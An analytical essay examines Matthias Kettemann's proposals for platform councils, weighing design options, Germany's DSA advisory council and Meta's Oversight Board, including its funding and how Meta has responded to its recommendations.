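# Matthias C. Kettemann's proposals for social media and platform councils

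## What a platform council is and why Kettemann thinks platforms need one

Platform councils, which many writers call social media councils, are bodies outside a social media company's management that help set or apply the company's rules on content, or monitor how the company does so. Political debate has moved onto services such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, whose owners decide which posts to remove and how many people see the rest. Matthias C. Kettemann, a scholar of international and internet law, has argued since 2021 that these decisions need a link to the public, which platform councils could provide.

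Kettemann works at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research (Hans-Bredow-Institut) in Hamburg and wrote *The Normative Order of the Internet* (2020), a theory of how rules arise online. Martin Fertmann, his co-author in 2021, was then writing a doctoral thesis at the same institute on what human rights standards require of platform councils. Wolfgang Schulz, the institute's director and a professor of media law, co-wrote a 2002 study of regulated self-regulation, in which the state sets a legal framework and companies or independent bodies fill in the details. Schulz and Kettemann edited the results of the 2022–2023 Platform://Democracy project, which brought together more than 30 researchers from around the world.

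### The definition and three near cases

Kettemann and Fertmann (2021), in *Platform-Proofing Democracy*, define a platform council as an external structure with at least one of these tasks: writing the rules for content on a social network, applying them, deciding how easily people can find or see content, or monitoring the platform's own work on any of this. It may act alongside the company or in its place. The definition includes visibility because a platform can leave a post online and still make sure hardly anyone reads it, often without the user noticing.

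Several companies have bodies that only superficially resemble a platform council. By 2021 TikTok had set up advisory councils for the EU, the Asia-Pacific region and the United States, whose members included former politicians and civil society figures. As far as Kettemann and Fertmann could establish, these councils neither made their own public statements nor reported on their activities, and nothing in law or in TikTok's own commitments made them independent. The company could also drop members without good cause. Twitter's Trust and Safety Council had non-governmental organisations as members, but Kettemann and Fertmann saw it as little more than a forum where the company collected non-binding opinions. Twitter disbanded it after the company changed owners.

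The third near case comes from Germany's Network Enforcement Act, a law on the removal of unlawful content. It let large networks join a recognised self-regulatory institution and send it difficult posts for legal review. In 2021 only one such institution was active, a review panel run by the FSM, an association for voluntary self-regulation. Kettemann and Fertmann blame the panel's limits on the law rather than on the people running it. The panel could rule only on whether content was unlawful, not on ranking or on the much larger body of posts that platforms remove for breaking their terms of use. It did not build up case law from its decisions or examine how a platform had handled a post before submitting it. The law relied on fines to improve platforms' general procedures.

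Kettemann and Fertmann apply more criteria here than their definition includes. The definition doesn't mention independence or public reporting, yet TikTok's and Twitter's bodies fail on those grounds. The German panel arguably meets the definition, since it was external and applied rules to content, but it falls short of the purpose they give platform councils, which is to improve how a company governs speech beyond the single case.

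Kettemann and Fertmann credit the idea to others. German lawyers were discussing "cyber courts" for disputes over blogs in 2012, and American writers proposed a "Content Congress" in 2018. They say the current debate owes most to two non-governmental organisations. Global Partners Digital suggested an independent body that would give platforms non-binding guidance on their rules, and ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, proposed the "social media council". David Kaye, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, took up ARTICLE 19's concept in his 2018 report, citing press councils as a model and urging companies to make an industry-wide accountability mechanism a top priority. Facebook announced its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, in the same year, and Kettemann and Fertmann warn against equating the concept with that one body.

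### Private rules for public debate

The argument for platform councils starts from the claim that platforms set the rules for spaces that democratic debate now needs. Each large platform runs a private order, a system of rules, enforcement and appeals that users accept by contract. In *Platform://Democracy*, Kettemann and Schulz (2023) regard such orders as legitimate in principle and often successful. But they worry that one company writes the rules, enforces them and judges complaints about its own enforcement, in places where people now argue over basic public questions.

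Kettemann calls the result a hybrid order, a communication space that is usually privately owned but carries public debate. Company rules and state law shape it together. State actors take part alongside private users, and the company's goals sometimes match public values and sometimes conflict with them. Kettemann and Fertmann credit the term to the legal scholar Ladeur, who in 2012 imagined a hybrid legal order for the "hybrid" new media. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas went further and proclaimed a constitutional imperative to maintain a functioning public sphere, but Patberg observes in *What is Social Media's Place in Democracy?* (2025) that he left open what that would require.

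*Setting Rules for 2.7 Billion* (Kettemann and Schulz 2020) reports a pilot study inside Facebook of how the company writes its content rules. Kettemann spent a week in August 2019 sitting in on meetings of the Product Policy team, which drafts the Community Standards, Facebook's main set of content rules. The study also included interviews, document reviews and further online meetings from July to December. He made 751 numbered notes and followed fifteen rule changes that were under way at the same time.

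In the procedure he observed, a change began with a signal, for instance from content reviewers, outside research or a wider social trend. A coordinator then took it through working groups, a literature review and talks with outside experts and organisations. Finally, a forum of about 30 employees at headquarters and some 75 in other offices adopted or rejected it. Staff referred constantly to what outsiders had told them, but almost never to national law or specific human rights norms, even when they had a background in human rights. One member of the team said, "We are making rules up." Kettemann and Schulz concluded that Facebook was building a largely independent legal order around the value it calls "voice".

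The study is good evidence that platform rule-making resembles lawmaking, but weaker evidence about motives. Kettemann heard nobody argue for or against a rule on commercial grounds, but the authors concede that staff may have already absorbed such considerations or discussed them in meetings he did not attend. They could not establish how much Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders intervened. They also call the study a snapshot that does not support generalisation. Facebook checked the text for confidential information before publication and asked for no removals. The agreement with the company prevents other researchers from seeing the notes.

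In their 2023 report, Kettemann and Schulz quote the house rules of the image-generation company Midjourney, "We are not a democracy", and agree that nobody elects a company's managers. They add that users do have power over a business if its market functions well. The objection that users who dislike a platform's rules can leave therefore depends on how well the market works. Kettemann and Fertmann hold that network effects and acquisitions have left a few firms dominant, and a person who leaves a dominant network also leaves the audience behind.

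The media scholar Martin Andree, whose remarks at a Frankfurt debate appear in epd medien's *Medienwissenschaftler Andree* (2026), also thinks that platforms lock people in and control Germany's democratic forum. But his remedies are open standards, a 30 percent cap on any platform's market share, and liability for illegal content. If those measures made leaving easy, dissatisfied users would have less need of a council. The measures would do less for people who never joined, since a platform's rules shape elections and public arguments for them too. Kettemann and Schulz include these non-users among the people whose interests a council should serve, which seems to me a better argument for one than the difficulty of leaving.

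### A say for the people affected

Kettemann and Fertmann then appeal to the principle that people should have a say in the rules that govern them. They treat this as the core achievement of the democratic revolutions and ask why it should no longer apply when a company makes the rules. They support this with human rights standards, which have the advantage of addressing companies directly.

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, endorsed in 2011, companies should respect human rights in everything they do.

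The principles extend to writing and applying terms of use, and to remedying harm that a company's business causes. They are soft law, so no court enforces them as such, but they describe a fair complaints body as independent, open to everyone affected and transparent about its methods. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers came closer to the idea of participation in its 2018 recommendation on internet intermediaries. It asked companies to draft and apply their policies transparently, accountably and inclusively, to seek to work with organisations representing users before changing them, and to offer effective remedies. The Council of Europe has since added a recommendation on online safety and the empowerment of users, which Digital Watch's *Platforms’ Accountability to Strengthen the Digital Public Sphere* (2026) describes as common ground for holding platforms to account.

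None of this requires a platform council. A company could consult widely, run a decent appeals system and claim to have done what the Committee of Ministers asked. Facebook was already consulting people in 2019, but they had no right to the influence it gave them. The pilot study found that Facebook chose whom to speak to, held most of the conversations in private and usually did not disclose the names. It also tended to return to people who had been helpful before. Kettemann and Schulz suspected a bias towards individual liberties over social rights as well.

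Direct votes have not worked well either. Starting in 2009, Facebook let users vote on its privacy policy, but a final vote three years later ended the system, according to *A Democracy called Facebook?*, an empirical assessment of the experiment. Kettemann and Schulz accept that ordinary democratic procedures are hard to apply to moderation practices and ranking algorithms. They propose a council instead, in which a smaller group speaks for the public.

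The project's goal is enhanced legitimacy, by which Kettemann and Schulz mean adding elements that make the impact of private action on public communication "appear (more) just". A platform can do this by letting more people take part in rule-making or by tying its rules more closely to human rights. These approaches can conflict, since a representative group of users might well vote for a rule that human rights standards forbid. Because of the word "appear", a body that made rules look fairer without making them fairer would satisfy the definition, although Kettemann and Schulz plainly want more than that.

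### Why the state cannot simply write the rules

If platforms make rules without public backing, the natural remedy is a law. Many politicians said so in January 2021, when platforms suspended Donald Trump after the storming of the US Capitol. Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, found it problematic that platform managers rather than lawmakers were making such decisions.

For *Can Platforms Cancel Politicians?* (2021), Kettemann and Fertmann asked more than 30 researchers the same nine questions about how 15 European countries had reacted to the suspension and what their laws allowed. The study came out as a working paper in 2021 and as a journal article in 2022. According to the Hans-Bredow-Institut's summary of the 2021 paper, most politicians criticised the suspension and wanted states to make such decisions. But officeholders usually cannot invoke fundamental rights when they act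 in an official capacity, and no surveyed country obliged social networks to carry official information. Such a duty would probably be constitutional only in narrow circumstances, such as disaster prevention.

The survey supports the claim that there is a gap between what politicians demand and what the law can deliver. It offers less evidence about councils. Most of the countries had experience with press, media or broadcasting councils, but contributors from only four reported a debate about platform councils. The survey was exploratory and used short country reports instead of full legal analyses. A sitting president is also an odd test case for rules that mostly affect ordinary users.

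The legal reason for the gap is clearest in Germany. The state may ban unlawful speech, but the constitution requires that public opinion form independently of the state. Kettemann and Fertmann therefore think that extending the Network Enforcement Act to speech that is "legal, but harmful" would probably be unconstitutional. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work*, an article on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms' duties, makes a similar argument about the European Commission. Freedom of expression binds the Commission directly, so it should design procedures through which civil society can refine the standards, rather than define their substance itself.

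If lawmakers may not write rules for lawful speech, it is also unclear how far they may force platforms to accept a council that does. Kettemann and Fertmann acknowledge this and expect platforms to set up the first councils voluntarily, though perhaps under political pressure.

The limit does not keep the state out altogether. By 2020 a growing number of German courts had held that fundamental rights restrict what Facebook and YouTube may delete, even where users had agreed to stricter terms, while American courts kept rejecting comparable claims. Menschen Machen Medien's *Neue Regeln für große Plattformen* (2026) reports that the German states plan to make platforms such as Instagram and TikTok regularly show public-value journalism in personal feeds. This plan weakens the argument, because in 2023 Kettemann and Schulz had listed recommendation algorithms, where they affect diversity of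 content, among the matters that neither platforms alone nor state rules should govern. The premise holds up best for decisions about which lawful opinions to remove, since German lawmakers evidently believe they have more room to regulate what platforms promote.

### The fig-leaf objection

Even if an outside body is the best available link between platforms and the public, it might still do harm. A company could point to its council whenever critics complained, grant relief in a few visible cases and carry on as before. Kettemann and Fertmann call this the core risk. They also discuss a related concern that councils may stabilise private power without changing how companies use it. They trace this concern to a 2019 essay by McSherry for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

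Their reply draws on the separation of powers. They argue that distributing a platform's decision-making power even slightly more widely is a gain, and that nobody should reject it on principle just because more could be done. Small improvements in accountability, they write, "can only be positive". They add that Germany's press and broadcasting councils have been criticized for decades but have survived because nobody found a workable alternative.

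This is a sound answer to people who think councils do too little. It does not meet the fig-leaf objection that a council might leave the public worse off by reducing pressure on the company. Kettemann and Fertmann themselves expect councils to relieve some of the pressure for regulation. If a weak council delays a stronger law, the net effect could be negative, which would make the claim "can only be positive" false. Two years later Kettemann and Schulz listed weaker state regulators, confusion over responsibility and "ethics-washing" among the possible drawbacks, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier confidence. The survival of press councils does not settle the matter either, because an institution that works badly can last if there are no alternatives.

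The stronger part of the reply is the set of conditions Kettemann and Fertmann attach. A council should report how far the company has carried out the improvements the council proposed, researchers should get the data to check those reports, and civil society groups should monitor both the council and the company. When Kettemann and Fertmann examined the Oversight Board's first decisions in 2021, Facebook appeared to be cooperating, but outsiders still lacked much of the data they needed to tell how far its practices had changed.

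## How a council could be designed and what Kettemann recommends

In 2021, Kettemann and Fertmann thought there was too little evidence to settle on the best design for a platform council, so they weighed the main options rather than proposing a complete plan. Several features that would make a council stronger would also give companies less reason to accept one.

### What the council would do

A purely advisory council is the least demanding kind for a company, which can ignore its advice. Kettemann and Fertmann warn that it may therefore have little influence. A quasi-legislative council helps write the rules and could even be a parliament of users. But if its votes were binding, the company could lose control of its own service, which few businesses would accept voluntarily.

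A quasi-judicial council reviews individual decisions after a complaint, as a court would. It gives users somewhere to turn outside the company, but it cannot keep up with the volume of cases. *Good advice* (Berger, Freihse and colleagues, 2023), which Kettemann co-wrote, reports 191 Oversight Board decisions between January 2021 and April 2023. In 2022 alone, about 1.3 million cases reached the company or the board.

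Even users who win a complaint may gain little, because a post restored after months comes too late for the discussion it was part of. Kettemann and Fertmann give the example of a breast cancer awareness campaign post from October 2020, on which the Oversight Board ruled the following January. A complaints system also doesn't catch what users don't notice, such as shadowbanning, where a platform hides posts without telling their author.

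Kettemann and Fertmann would have the council pick a small number of leading cases, whose results can change how the company handles many similar ones. They favour combining this work with a role in rule-making, as ARTICLE 19 and Stanford's Global Digital Policy Incubator had already proposed. The combination makes sense because complaints show where a rule fails, and a say in the rules gives the council a way to fix it. They also want the council to help assess the ranking and filtering that users cannot see, whatever its other tasks are.

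### Who would set it up and who would sit on it

Companies can create a voluntary council without waiting for a law, but this also lets them set its terms. A legal framework could make participation more dependable, if constitutional limits on regulating lawful speech allow one.

Kettemann and Fertmann expected the first councils to be voluntary, but noted that two other German scholars, Jarren and Gostomzyk, thought a legal framework was already worth considering. They also saw a middle course, in which politicians could back a concrete proposal and point out that the alternative was stricter regulation. Courts and authorities could later draw on the council's decisions when interpreting existing legal duties, which might give a voluntary council some legal weight. German lawmakers have similarly used the press's own code of conduct to explain statutory duties for media.

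A council could include experts, representatives of organised groups, or citizens drawn by lot. Experts can better foresee a rule's side effects, but nobody chose them to speak for the public. Representatives of organised groups speak for a constituency, but leave out people who have no strong organisation. Citizens drawn by lot could represent those people. Alexandra Geese, a member of the European Parliament, supports this option. Kettemann and Fertmann see some promise in it at a time of political polarisation, but doubt that people without specialist knowledge should draft binding rules or judge complaints on their own. They recommend a mixture of representation and expertise.

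### How far its authority would reach

A national council is closest to local language, law and politics. A global one can deal with cross-border campaigns and apply one standard to a worldwide service, but it may overlook local practice. Regional councils fall in between. Kettemann and Fertmann think a regional council would suit Europe because EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights already provide common standards. They also suggest that national councils could join a global association that would define good practice.

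African contributors to the 2023 report edited by Kettemann and Schulz make the strongest case for national councils. Grace Githaiga writes that during Kenya's 2022 elections, civil society groups felt that platforms' moderators did not understand regional languages or consider the cultural setting. Khadijah El-Usman finds a similar problem in Nigeria, but adds that governments enforcing their own platform rules often violate human rights. Kuda Hove proposes a voluntary council in each country, adapted from the bodies that regulate the printed press, with seats for academics, users, civil society and minorities. This would avoid giving the government control, but a company with little business in a small country would have little reason to listen to that country's council.

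A council could have authority over one platform or the whole industry. A council for a single platform needs only one company's consent, so it is easier to start, but its survival depends on that company. An industry-wide council would be more independent, but it would have to deal with many different sets of rules, and competition law may restrict firms from coordinating their policies. Kettemann and Fertmann suggest starting with one or two companies and expanding later, although a firm may not want to join a council that a competitor built.

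### What broadcasting councils can teach

Social groups have long supervised public broadcasting in Germany. Each public broadcaster has a broadcasting council, whose members come from groups such as unions, employers' associations, churches and environmental organisations. The council checks whether the broadcaster fulfils its legal duties. The Federal Constitutional Court regards council members as trustees of the general public's interests, so a member from a church or union is meant to serve the public rather than just lobby for that group.

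Kettemann and Fertmann borrow their reasoning from the court's 1986 ruling on broadcasting freedom. Under that reasoning, a medium that shapes public opinion should not belong to the state or to a few powerful interests. The court accepted an arrangement in which an external body makes all significant decisions, provided that the body was independent of the state and open to the influence of the main forces in society. The law also had to prevent anyone from gaining concentrated power over public opinion.

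This suits platforms well because it offers a way to supervise speech without putting the government in charge. But the court asked for two safeguards, and a platform council would provide only the first. Where a few companies already dominate the market, the court's 1986 reasoning supports limiting their power as much as it supports creating a council.

Kettemann and Fertmann recommend using the law and research on broadcasting councils to develop a model for platform councils, but without copying the broadcasting model, because platforms need a different kind of control. A broadcaster is responsible for a limited number of programmes, and a council can measure it against its public mission. Platforms have no comparable mission and sort an enormous number of other people's posts, usually automatically. A platform council would have to examine the platform's systems and work closely with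 the company while remaining independent of it.

They also want to make the model more representative, for instance by drawing some members by lot. German constitutional law allows this because it does not require every member to come from an association. Two years later Kettemann and Schulz wrote more bluntly that broadcasting councils have more men than women and a high average age, and that they underrepresent poor people, disabled people and several minorities. They added that hardly any associations still speak for large parts of society. Experts whom Berger and colleagues consulted similarly said that the councils still largely reflect the visible social structures of the 1980s.

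### What the Platform://Democracy project found

Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, funded the Platform://Democracy project. The Leibniz Institute in Hamburg ran it with the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin and a department of the University of Innsbruck. The project's researchers worked in four regional "research clinics" (Africa, the Americas, Asia-Pacific and Europe) and wrote short essays on councils and related institutions. Kettemann and Schulz then drew the results together.

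The evidence consists of commissioned essays and comparisons, and nobody set up different councils to measure which worked better. Kettemann and Schulz acknowledge that the essays offer limited evidence on how best to build a council, and they recommend trying several models and comparing their effects. The project is more useful for identifying the trade-offs in designing a council than for showing how to balance them.

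The best-known trade-off concerns size. A larger council can include more of society, which may make its decisions more legitimate, but it will have more difficulty reaching them. Kettemann and Schulz state this as a result of the project. Berger and colleagues, in a paper published in July 2023, present almost the same sentence as a hypothesis, which they examined in a workshop with invited experts, including people from YouTube and the Oversight Board. The claim is plausible, but neither publication supports it with data on how councils of different sizes perform.

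A second difficulty is that the people who best understand a platform's technology may have worked for the company or still have ties to it. A council may misunderstand what it is supervising if it excludes them, but may adopt the company's view of the problem if it relies on them. Kettemann and Schulz ask for a balance but give no rule for finding one. A council could at least require such experts to disclose their ties and let them advise without voting.

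Access to data is harder still. Berger and colleagues say a council needs, at a minimum, company data, access to the platform for monitoring, and measurements of what interventions achieve. But the information a council most needs, such as how a ranking system works, is often what a company most wants to keep confidential, and users' privacy limits access further. Without the data, a council has to take the company's word for whether anything has changed, and so could become the fig leaf that critics fear.

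Kettemann and Schulz also distinguish internal councils, which platforms create on their own terms, from external ones, which others introduce and which may be voluntary or compulsory. They classify the Oversight Board as internal. In 2021, Kettemann and Fertmann had defined all platform councils as external and included the board among them. The earlier definition concerned whether a council is outside a company's management, while the later distinction concerns who creates it. A council that a company creates outside its own management can therefore be external under the first and internal under the second.

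### From voluntary councils to an expert commission

By 2023 Kettemann's recommendations had changed, and he and Schulz now thought that regulated self-regulation seemed the most effective approach. Within the state's framework, companies would have a reason to work with a council because doing so would help them meet their legal obligations. Berger and colleagues suggest that under the DSA, councils could settle disputes out of court, help write codes of conduct for online advertising, or assess the risks that very large platforms pose to society. They consider platforms, governments and auditing firms unsuitable for assessing these risks because of their incentives and competences.

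Moving to a legal framework addresses a weakness of voluntary councils, which last only as long as a company wants them. But a legal framework can also entrench a bad design, as Germany's Network Enforcement Act did with the FSM's review panel. Its details therefore matter at least as much as the decision to have one.

The second change is that the new body Kettemann and Schulz proposed would work only on rules, not on individual posts. In 2021, handling complaints had been half of the preferred design. They now concluded that a council set up to judge individual posts faces problems of representation that are "almost impossible to solve", because no single body can include every cultural and social perspective in a complex society. They still wanted several kinds of council to operate in parallel and hold each other to account.

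The proposed commission is modelled on the Venice Commission, formally the European Commission for Democracy through Law. The Venice Commission is an independent body within the Council of Europe that gives states expert advice on constitutional law and democratic institutions, focusing on good practice and minimum standards. The new commission would do similar work for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law on platforms. Its members would come from research centres, expert networks and other organisations that already work on platform governance.

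Kettemann and Schulz name four subjects for it:

- exceptions for public figures, such as whether a politician's post may stay online when the same post by someone else would not
- inauthentic behaviour, such as networks of fake accounts
- the treatment of media content
- the effect of recommendation algorithms on the diversity of what people see

They chose these subjects because the public has a particular interest in them and because neither platforms alone nor state rules should settle them. The commission would not deal with individual posts. The companies would presumably remain responsible for most everyday rules, such as those on spam.

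The proposal no longer tries to represent everyone, which avoids the problem of how to do so. A commission of experts could tie platform rules more closely to human rights, but it would do little for participation, the project's other way to increase legitimacy.

It is also unclear from the model why a company would follow the commission's advice. The Venice Commission belongs to an organisation that states have chosen to join. Kettemann and Schulz do not specify who would appoint or pay for the new commission, or whether platforms would have to answer it. In their paper, Kettemann, Berger and their co-authors call it a key prerequisite that a council's recommendations bind the platform. A consultative commission would meet that condition only if a law or a contract made its recommendations binding.

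### The German test case

The German government that took office in 2021 promised in its coalition agreement to advance "the establishment of platform councils". An advisory council to the Digital Services Coordinator followed. The Coordinator oversees the DSA in Germany and is part of the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur). While the council was still being planned, Kettemann and Schulz described it as a cross-platform council and recommended watching it closely as a test case.

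GFF (2023), a German civil rights organisation, complained that neither the draft law nor its explanatory notes made clear what the council was supposed to do, and asked for fixed and equal shares of seats for civil society, research and business. The final law, the *Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz*, is more precise. Eight of the council's 16 members represent civil society, four represent research and four represent business associations. Companies cannot be members. Parliament nominates the members, a ministry appoints them for the parliamentary term, and they do not take instructions from anyone.

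The council advises the coordinator and other authorities on basic questions of enforcement, proposes general recommendations and raises topics for research. It should meet at least once a quarter, in public unless it decides otherwise, and it reports to parliament every year. It may also ask the authorities about their work. Parliament added this right, according to Tabea Rößner, then chair of its digital affairs committee, in a statement published by the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion (2024). Trade secrets remain protected, and the council has no powers over the platforms.

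This is hardly a platform council by Kettemann and Fertmann's definition. It advises the authority that monitors platforms but does not monitor them itself, and it does not write or apply a company's content rules. At most it can show whether social groups can usefully take part in enforcing public law, not whether a company would accept outsiders' views on which lawful posts to remove.

The coordinator's limited authority narrows the test further. Only the European Commission supervises very large platforms' duties on systemic risks, and many other matters go to the country where a company is based. In the minutes of the council's sixth meeting, *Öffentliches Protokoll über die 6. Sitzung des Beirates* (2025), an official says that around 85 percent of complaints concern services based outside Germany. The coordinator's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), shows that 237 of the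 255 complaints it passed to other EU countries in 2025 went to Ireland.

The council has never been at full strength. Its minutes and attendance list (Beirat beim Digital Services Coordinator, 2024) show that it began work in September 2024 with 14 members, seven of them from civil society. The second council, appointed in December 2025, has 12. *Newly composed Advisory Council of the Digital Services Coordinator elects new Chair* (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026) lists only five of them under civil society, including a public prosecutor and a former minister of state. The other three are from non-governmental organisations, the same number as from business associations, although the law gives civil society half the seats. Tobias Mast of Kettemann's own institute, who is thanked in the 2023 report for his contribution, has sat on both councils. His membership gives the institute a close view of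 the test case, but it also means an outside evaluation would be more credible.

The minutes show a working body with modest influence. At the January 2026 meeting, the coordinator accepted the council's suggestion to show more clearly how complaint numbers develop (*Öffentliches Protokoll über die 7. Sitzung des Beirates*, 2026). The members collected their individual views on the EU's plans to revise its digital laws but, because time was short, did not agree on a joint position. One business representative asked the coordinator to share more information without being asked, which suggests that a right to ask questions does not by itself keep the council well enough informed.

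Serving on a council can also have personal consequences. In December 2025 the US government imposed entry bans on the two managing directors of HateAid, an organisation that reports illegal content to platforms. According to the minutes, one of them, Josephine Ballon, was still the council's vice chair at the time.

The *Öffentliches Protokoll über die 8. Sitzung des Beirates* (2026) records that in June 2026 the council unanimously decided to form a working group on trusted flaggers. Platforms must give priority to these organisations' reports of illegal content. The group was to draft a response to the European Commission's proposed guidelines. Because the council's legal task is to advise the coordinator, the members planned to send the response to the coordinator and publish it online, where the Commission could also read it. They also extended their work programme to stand-alone chatbots,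 starting with whether the DSA covers them.

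## Meta's Oversight Board as the test case

When Kettemann and Fertmann published their study in May 2021, the Oversight Board had been deciding cases for only a few months. Its long public record since then is the best available check on what they expected of platform councils.

Mark Zuckerberg proposed the Board in 2018 as an appeals body that would work "almost like a Supreme Court". According to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, Facebook was then facing widespread condemnation over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and its failure to deal with hate speech during the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. The company consulted academics, politicians and civil society groups for more than a year and announced the first 20 members in May 2020. It renamed itself Meta in 2021.

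### How a case moves through the Board

People who disagree with Meta's decision about a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads can appeal to the Oversight Board after exhausting the company's own appeals (Oversight Board, 2024). The Board chooses which appeals to hear, looking for cases that could affect users around the world, matter greatly to public debate or raise questions about Meta's policies, according to Chu's legal comparison, *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance* (January 2026). Meta can also refer cases to the Board, and it can rule a case out if it might involve a legal obligation.

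A panel of five members hears each case, with at least one from the region the post concerns. This addresses a small part of the African contributors' complaint about regional languages, but one member cannot know every language of a region. Outsiders can also submit comments, and many do so to explain local idioms and politics.

The user and Meta both submit written arguments, but the user is limited to a form that allows 1,000 to 2,000 characters and no attachments. Almost all other facts come from Meta, and the Board can only request them. The panel then asks whether Meta's decision fits the company's content rules, its stated values and its human rights commitments, and publishes its reasons.

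Meta must carry out the Board's decision to remove, restore or leave up a post within seven days, unless doing so would break the law. It should also treat identical posts in a parallel context the same way. This duty rests on Meta's own commitment, and Kettemann and Fertmann point out that no "hard" mechanism enforces it. Meta must also respond publicly to the Board's recommendations on rules and enforcement, normally within 60 days, but it may reject them. The same applies to policy advisory opinions, in which the Board gives guidance on a general question.

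### Who pays and who appoints

In 2021, Kettemann and Fertmann reported that Facebook was funding the Board through a $130 million trust for 2020 to 2026. In 2022, Meta promised another $150 million. The Oversight Board said at the time that, under the trust's terms, the company cannot take the money back and the trust can spend it only on the Board.

Later payments were much smaller. Meta contributed at least $30 million in 2024, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*, which cites Reuters. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cited unnamed sources who said that Meta had cut its funding significantly, was referring fewer cases and might stop paying after 2028. Meta contributed another $13 million in May. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Board co-chair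 Carozza wrote that the new money secured the Board's work through 2028 and that Meta had promised to keep referring difficult cases.

Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot punish the Board for a ruling by withdrawing money it has already paid. But Meta can still let the trust run out of money, and the funding is due to end in 2028. The Board now has to judge the company while relying on it for the further funding it needs to survive.

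Meta also has influence over the membership. It appoints the trustees, who appoint and pay the members and can remove them. Chu cites a report that Meta declined to select Renée DiResta, a researcher who had criticised its content moderation.

Facebook designed the Board so that other platforms could join, which would have reduced this dependence. Kettemann and Fertmann doubted that competitors would want to, given the Board's close ties to Facebook. So far they have been right. Carozza writes that other companies have "not yet embraced" this level of scrutiny.

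### The 2021 assessment and its arithmetic

Kettemann and Fertmann called the Board a "first important example" of a platform council, though not a model for all the others. They argued that different kinds of council should compete. They thought the Board was serious about defining its own role, and they expected it to improve Facebook's system gradually.

One of their reservations was the Board's scale. By March 2021 the Board had published decisions on a dozen cases, while Facebook, they wrote, made around three million decisions on removing content every day. They called the Board's output a "water molecule" in the ocean.

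The daily figure does not match their own data. In a footnote they give a total of 116.7 million measures against content for July to September 2020, leaving out spam and fake accounts. Over 92 days, that comes to about 1.27 million a day, less than half the number in the text. (The categories they list add up to only 114.7 million, which would lower the average slightly.)

The Board's dozen decisions amount to one for every 250,000 removals in a single day on the published figure, or one for about every 106,000 on the corrected one. It is fairer to compare decisions and removals over the same period. If Facebook kept up its pace during the Board's first six months, the Board made one decision for every 45 million removals on the published figure, or one for every 19 million on the corrected one.

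The mistake does not affect their conclusion. At the lower rate, the Board would have to decide more than 460 cases a year to review even one removal in a million. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) puts its total at over 200 decisions in more than five years. That total also casts doubt on Berger and colleagues' figure of 191 decisions by April 2023. They may have counted recommendations instead.

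### Two early cases

Instagram removed a breast cancer awareness post for nudity, and the Board ruled on the case after the campaign had ended. The Board concluded from this delay that its decisions needed to affect more than the individual case.

The Oversight Board added recommendations to its ruling, and its table records Meta's response. Meta published information showing that it had improved its automated detection to avoid wrongly flagging posts about breast cancer symptoms. It showed only partial progress on always telling users which rule they had broken. The Board had only Meta's word on whether it told users when automation had acted against their posts. The ruling came too late for the person who complained, but the improved detection may have spared many others the same problem.

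The Board's May 2021 decision on Donald Trump's account shows the limits of its role. In *One Council to Rule Them All* (2021), Kettemann and Fertmann wrote that the Board "tossed the ball back" by telling Facebook to reconsider the ban and clarify its rules and penalties. The Board also told the company to examine whether its recommendation algorithms and design had contributed to polarisation and the storming of the Capitol. Kettemann and Fertmann called these demands sensible and approved of the Board's refusal to settle the ban itself, because this returned responsibility to Facebook.

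They also asked whether a private advisory body should make such demands, since in Germany courts and lawmakers usually remind platforms of their social responsibility. The Board had very limited means to check whether Facebook complied. The request about algorithms was probably the most important part of the decision for the public, but the Board could not order it.

### The objections and the leading-case reply

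Critics argued that the Board heard too few cases to make a difference, depended too much on Facebook and could examine little except deletions. Some set up a rival "Real Facebook Oversight Board" and called for state regulation. They also complained that the official Board had started work only after the 2020 US presidential election. Several German legal scholars feared that a private tribunal could weaken the legal protection that states provide or make it harder for users to sue.

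Kettemann and Fertmann reply that a leading case can prompt a correction to a rule or a detection tool, which can affect millions of posts that no panel will ever see. They add that a body hearing so few cases is unlikely to displace the courts, because a judge would hardly tell users to rely on a remedy they have almost no chance of getting.

The point about courts is convincing, and the DSA has since preserved access to national courts. The rest of the reply depends on Meta's cooperation, because the most important improvements come from recommendations the company can refuse. The reply also does little to address the Board's narrow mandate. Chu lists advertising, platform design, data collection and the recommendation algorithm among the subjects outside the Board's jurisdiction, and a leading case about a deleted post will not extend its jurisdiction to them.

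The Board's mandate has grown somewhat. In *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) announced on Meta's behalf that the Board would review the company's approach to disabling accounts for the first time. In June 2026 the Board found that one ban raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). Losing an account can harm users far more than losing a post.

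### How many recommendations Meta has adopted

Yoshino and Lemos, both members of the Board, write that it has made more than 300 recommendations and that Meta has adopted roughly 75 percent of them in whole or in part. They say this is the Board's own count.

Other counts are lower. The Board's website lists 60 percent of more than 250 recommendations as implemented or in progress. Chu, using the Board's annual reporting, finds that only 75 of 266 recommendations (28 percent) showed any implementation between January 2021 and May 2023. Part of the gap is probably because some changes take years. The website's total also looks out of date, because Turner reports that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025.

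The 75 percent figure also depends on what counts as adoption. The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* sorts Meta's progress into seven categories. The strongest requires published information demonstrating that Meta has carried out the recommendation. A weaker one covers changes that Meta reports, or describes as work it already does, without publishing evidence. Yoshino and Lemos do not say which categories they include in the 75 percent.

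Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* uses the company's own labels. "Implementing in part" means that Meta agrees with a recommendation's overall aim and has done, or will do, related work, which could be much less than the Board asked for. But the Board's ratings are not always stricter than Meta's. In another table, the Board rated one recommendation as demonstrably implemented although Meta claimed only partial implementation.

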